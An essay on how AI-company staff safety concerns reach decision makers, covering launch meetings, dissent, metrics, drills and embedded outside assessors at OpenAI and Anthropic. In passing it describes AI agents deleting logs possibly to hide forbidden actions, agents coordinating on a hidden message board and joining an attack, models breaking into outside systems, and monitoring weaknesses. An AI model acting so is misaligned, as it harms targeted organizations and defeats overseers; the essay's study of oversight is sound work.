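If a company holds four release meetings a quarter, about six concerns will reach each meeting under the middle screen. Discussing them for ten minutes each will take an hour. The meeting needs the decision maker, the person leading the launch, someone from each team that has evidence, and the owner of each concern. Whoever raised a concern should attend the discussion of it. Because the chair decides when a discussion has gone on long enough, the chair should be someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

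The participants have to agree beforehand on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI put it on the people who were worried when it asked whether testers' impressions were enough to hold back GPT-4o. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same burden before the Challenger launch. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra in August 2026. It told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), and this uncertainty was enough for it to expand testing and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

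The side that wants to launch should have to provide evidence about the particular concern. Good results count against a concern only if they would probably have been worse had the concern been right. Suppose the people deciding on GPT-4o had thought there was a 30% chance that the testers had noticed a real problem. Users like flattery, so an A/B test might have had a 90% chance of a good result whether or not the model was sycophantic. A good result would then have left the chance of a real problem at 30%. A test designed to detect sycophancy might give a good result 90% of the time for a sound model but only 20% for a sycophantic one. A good result on that test would have lowered the chance to about 9%.

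Nobody can prove that a model is safe in every respect, so this burden needs a limit. Before the meeting, the concern's owner and the person leading the launch can agree on a test that would settle the concern. For the deleted logs, the evaluators could set up 200 runs in which the agent does something forbidden and count how often it then deletes its log. Three deletions would suggest the agent is tidying up, and 160 would suggest it is hiding something. If the evaluators can't finish the test in time, the decision maker has to decide without it, and the minutes should record that.

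The meeting should also consider options between a full launch and no launch. OpenAI described its GPT-4o decision as a choice between deploying the update and withholding it. The volunteer trial it introduced afterwards would have given it a third option. Decision makers find it easier to take a vague worry seriously if they can respond with a week-long trial with a few thousand testers instead of calling off the launch.

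### Dissent and replies

Participants could write down their views before anybody speaks, so that they don't simply follow the most senior person. Anyone who still disagrees after the discussion should be able to attach a short written objection to the decision, as NASA's chief engineer and head of safety did before the 2006 Discovery launch. The objection should name an observable sign that would show the objector was right. A GPT-4o tester might have written, "If I'm right, it will praise obviously bad plans." OpenAI spent the first two days after the rollout monitoring how people used the model and what they reported, and a note like this would have given its staff something specific to look for.

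Signed objections require staff to trust the company. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the dismissals were over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside the norms of their jobs. They wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly before the dismissals, and that colleagues were now afraid because nobody knew what was allowed.

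The letter is useful evidence about rules, although outsiders can't judge the dismissals from one side's account. The three researchers said that policies on working with outside investigators were "being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face inquiry. People who don't know what they may share tend to share less, including things the company wants them to report. A company's written rules should specify what staff may discuss with outside evaluators, and promise that nobody will suffer for making an objection under the escalation rule, even if the objection is mistaken.

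Everyone who objects should get a written reply, ideally before the launch. It should give the decision, the reason, and what new evidence would change it. For the log concern, the decision maker might write, "We are launching on Tuesday. Safeguards will copy every log to a server the agent can't reach. If the copies show that it deletes logs more often after breaking a rule, we will withdraw it." The evaluator may still disagree, but she knows that the decision maker understood her, and she knows what to watch for. If the reply is about "a minor logging issue", she can see that her concern didn't reach the decision maker intact, and can say so before the launch.

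A rejected concern can also succeed later. *The Voice Cultivation Process* (Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno, 2021) followed ideas that lower-ranking members of a health care team put to people with more power. Some ideas survived an initial rejection because the person who first spoke up didn't have to keep arguing for them alone. Colleagues repeated an idea in later meetings, developed it, vouched for it, showed that it could work, or raised the underlying problem again.

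The study covered one team and mostly concerned improvements that could wait for months, whereas a safety concern may come up a week before launch. It still suggests that other staff should be able to read a rejected concern and add to it. A safeguards engineer who finds a fourth missing log in October could add her finding to the evaluator's note from June, and the new evidence would put the concern back on the agenda.

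## Checking that concerns arrive

A company with good escalation rules may still not know whether concerns reach the people who decide, because the chief executive and the board see only the concerns that arrive. OpenAI, for example, expects its managers to "promptly escalate issues". To check whether they do, a director would have to decide how many days "promptly" allows and find out what managers did with actual concerns.

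### What to measure

A board, a regulator or an outside assessor would learn most of what they need from four measures, although a company can make each measure look better without improving anything.

| Measure | How a company could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first observation to decision maker | Start the clock when a manager logs the concern, and leave out concerns that never arrive | Take the date from the first message or test result, and count missing concerns as late |
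| Share of concerns answered | Send everyone "Thank you, we are looking into it" | Ask the people who raised concerns whether the reply dealt with what they had said |
| Share that changed a decision | Count trivial changes, or discourage doubtful concerns | Have an outsider read a random sample |
| Staff survey | Publish only the company average, or hint that bad scores will hurt the team | Have an outsider hold the answers and compare sites and teams |

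The starting date can make a large difference to the measured delay. On 5 July, OpenAI's incident leaders still didn't know about the agents' message board. That was eight days after the alert that led responders to the board, but more than five weeks after a team first saw it in late May.

Leaving out lost concerns also makes the average delay look shorter than it is. Suppose staff raise ten concerns. Six reach the decision maker, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days, and four never do. The median for the six is 2.5 days. If the four lost concerns count as later than all the others, the median for all ten is 4.5 days, and the board can also see that 40% got lost.

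The share of concerns that change a decision has no correct value. If it stays at zero for a year, decision makers may be ignoring their staff, and if it is close to 100%, staff are probably raising only the concerns they are sure will change a decision. The change can be small, such as copying an agent's logs to a safe server before launch.

Surveys can cover people who have never raised a concern. They should ask about particular events, as the interviews that accompany a network map do, because most people will say they would speak up when the question is hypothetical. The results should be split by site and team. If 90% of 200 people in San Francisco say they would raise a concern but only 40% of 20 people in London do, the company average is still 85%. The outsider may have to combine very small teams to keep their answers anonymous.

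In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the respondents who checked designs for the regulator had perceived undue pressure, which shows how useful such a question can be. There is much less public evidence about AI companies. It consists mainly of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's statement that many employees distrust their company's policy and the letter from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. In that letter, Korbak and colleagues also mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development. Many staff were therefore willing to put their names to a general worry, but signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than telling a manager that next week's launch should wait.

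### What an empty log means

An empty log of concerns may mean that staff noticed nothing or that they kept quiet. An assessor can estimate roughly how many concerns are missing from a log by collecting concerns by a second method and comparing the two lists.

Suppose the log for a quarter has 40 concerns. An outside interviewer asks staff what worried them over the same period and hears about 30 concerns, of which 12 are also in the log. The interviewer heard about 12 of the 40 logged concerns, or 30%. If the interviewer heard about the same share of all concerns, the true total is 30 / 0.3 = 100, and 60 concerns never got into the log.

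Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that people who talk to the interviewer are no more likely than others to have used the log. Outspoken people probably do both, which would make the overlap between the two groups too large and the estimate of 60 missing concerns too low.

### Running a drill

A drill tests the route directly. It could work like this:

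1. An outside assessor prepares a realistic test concern, such as an agent that deletes its command log in 3 of 200 runs. The assessor lists the facts that have to survive: how often it happened, that nobody knows why, and that the company's monitoring reads the log.
2. An evaluator who has agreed to take part raises the concern as she would any other. Only she, the assessor and one senior technical person know that it is a drill.
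3. The assessor records who receives the concern, when, and what they pass on.
4. Once it reaches the decision maker, or the deadline passes, the assessor tells everyone involved, before anybody postpones a real launch.

The drill succeeds only if the decision maker gets the listed facts in time. If the chief executive hears about a "minor logging issue", the drill has failed even though a message arrived.

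This drill tests whether a concern moves between teams and up the hierarchy. It provides little evidence of whether staff would notice the problem or dare to mention it, because the assessor has asked the evaluator to speak and she knows nobody will punish her. To test noticing, the assessor could add the unusual transcripts to an ordinary batch of results and see whether anyone reports them. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays.

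A manager who suspects a drill will handle the concern with extra care, so the company shouldn't choose the dates or topics. It would be tempted to pick a familiar danger, such as help with a biological weapon, that every manager already knows to pass on. Drills can also do harm if staff start to dismiss real concerns as tests. Everyone should therefore treat a concern as real until the assessor says otherwise, and the company should tell staff in advance that it runs drills, but not when they will happen.

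### How much 20 successes prove

Suppose a company runs 20 drills and all of them succeed. If the route really fails with probability p, and the drills are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

A route that loses about 14% of concerns would still pass 20 drills in a row about one time in 20. If all 20 drills succeed, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A single failure in the 20 drills would raise that limit to about 22%.

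| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The limits apply only to routes like the ones tested. If the company spread its 20 drills evenly over four sites, it ran only five at each, and any one site could still be losing 45% of its concerns. If all 20 drills went through the same helpful manager, the company learned almost nothing about how other managers handle concerns.

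Running 59 drills at one a fortnight would take more than two years. OpenAI changed who oversaw its safety teams at least twice between March and July 2026, so many of the 59 would have tested an arrangement that had since been replaced. A company probably can't use drills to prove that its route is very reliable, but it can quickly discover that the route is bad. If 30% of concerns get lost, ten drills have a 97% chance of producing at least one failure, and the company learns from each failure where to look.

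In 2023 OpenAI promised regular safety drills to test itself against business pressure and its own culture. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework gave drills lower priority in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people attack safeguards to find weaknesses. In August 2026 OpenAI was still applying that framework but said it would revise it.

METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks red-teaming OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of exercise tests whether an alarm goes off. On 27 June the alarm did go off, and the on-call staff who investigated it advised that the test could continue. A drill would have been a better test of how staff respond to an alarm.

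### What outsiders can learn from documents

Outsiders without access to a company have to rely on what it publishes. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in 2025. They treated risk culture as one of six parts of governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, and transparency. To assess it, they looked for a commitment to safety from the top, a strong risk culture, and a culture in which staff speak up.

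The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. So most companies could promise a lot more by copying their competitors' existing commitments. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, the kind of search that would lead an evaluator to something like the deleted logs.

However, the researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could raise its score for speaking up by publishing a paragraph about its hotline, even if concerns still got lost.

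An outsider can learn more from a confidential document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers used only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

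Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested after they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. But the reviewers' only source was Anthropic's report, so they couldn't have discovered a staff concern that got lost before Anthropic wrote it.

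METR had much more access for a second review two weeks later. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

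METR did not need to find out how staff concerns reach decision makers to cover either subject. An assessor who wanted to know would have to talk to staff, which is possible in principle. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, drew on interviews with key employees. The assessor would also need to interview randomly chosen junior evaluators, because key employees' concerns are the most likely to get through.

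### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to its premises. They spent six days there instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

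They worked out from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board that agents set up after the tests restarted, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They dated the board's first message to the evening of 8 July and identified the agent that sent it. This board was newer than the one OpenAI's staff had come across in May and June.

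They could say much less about the people. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates OpenAI had set, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. But the agreed questions were about what the agents did, how they worked together, and how they reasoned. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were out of scope, as were the earlier incidents during training, including the behaviour a team saw in May.

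OpenAI's staff answered the investigators' questions, but the scope of the investigation gave the investigators no reason to ask the May team whom it had told, or the on-call staff why they let the test continue. The scope also didn't include confirming the claims in OpenAI's report, the source of most public information about those decisions. A reader who knows only that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume that they had checked OpenAI's account of who knew what.

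Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, including how a company responds to worrying behaviour, as much as on the model itself. Investigating that response would have required on-call notes, messages between staff, and private interviews with the people involved.

### Assessors who work inside the companies

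In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Anthropic started first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described the equipment and workspace Anthropic gave the team. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

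The terms for OpenAI's assessors differ. The table draws on the announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the OpenAI terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
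| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, test runs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A board committee gets the full findings |
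| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

The OpenAI assessments cover models, training and monitoring, and none focuses on how staff concerns are handled. METR's work at Anthropic may come closer, because Amodei's promise included checking whether the company follows its safety practices and reporting incidents.

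The rules on talking to OpenAI staff would make it hard to check whether concerns reach decision makers there. Suppose an evaluator wants to tell Apollo Research that she reported the deleted logs in June and never got an answer. If she isn't on the list of employees OpenAI has approved, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She therefore can't approach Apollo in confidence. Even if she is on the list, Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

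The best independent proof would be her message from June. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

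Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about the scope in early December. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, one of the principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. It is harder to justify for a finding that managers took no action on a warning for a month, because publishing that finding wouldn't help an attacker much.

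### Independence and permission

All these assessors depend on the company's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors have legal powers that a bank can't take away.

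METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that concern about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. But an assessor with the same concern, checking whether warnings reach decision makers, might hesitate to write that a named executive had ignored one.

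The company also controls the careers of the employees an assessor works with. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the next contact may be more careful about what to tell an outsider. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

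Even so, assessors who depend on a company's permission have been useful. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. METR didn't need any legal power for this, because staff found the gap just by preparing the transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

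A company that is willing to learn can therefore get a lot from an invited assessor, but an invitation is much weaker protection against a company that wants to hide something. Another difficulty is that companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, as Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). It is easier to make a testable claim about whether concerns arrive than about whether a model is safe. A company could claim, for example, that 95% of serious concerns reach the decision maker within three working days, and an assessor could test that.

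The board is the best place to start because it can order such a test without waiting for a new law. It should hire the assessor itself and agree that managers can't end the work early. The assessor should choose whom to interview, including people who have left, and be able to keep their names from the company. It also needs to read the messages and tickets connected with a sample of concerns, and to choose when to run drills. Transluce has already secured a useful agreement that the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive its findings without redactions.

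If the board doesn't want to know whether concerns arrive, only a regulator with the legal power to demand records and interviews can insist on finding out. The regulator could also require companies to publish how many drills they ran, how many concerns arrived intact, and how long those took to arrive. These figures wouldn't help a competitor build a better model, so a company would struggle to justify redacting them.
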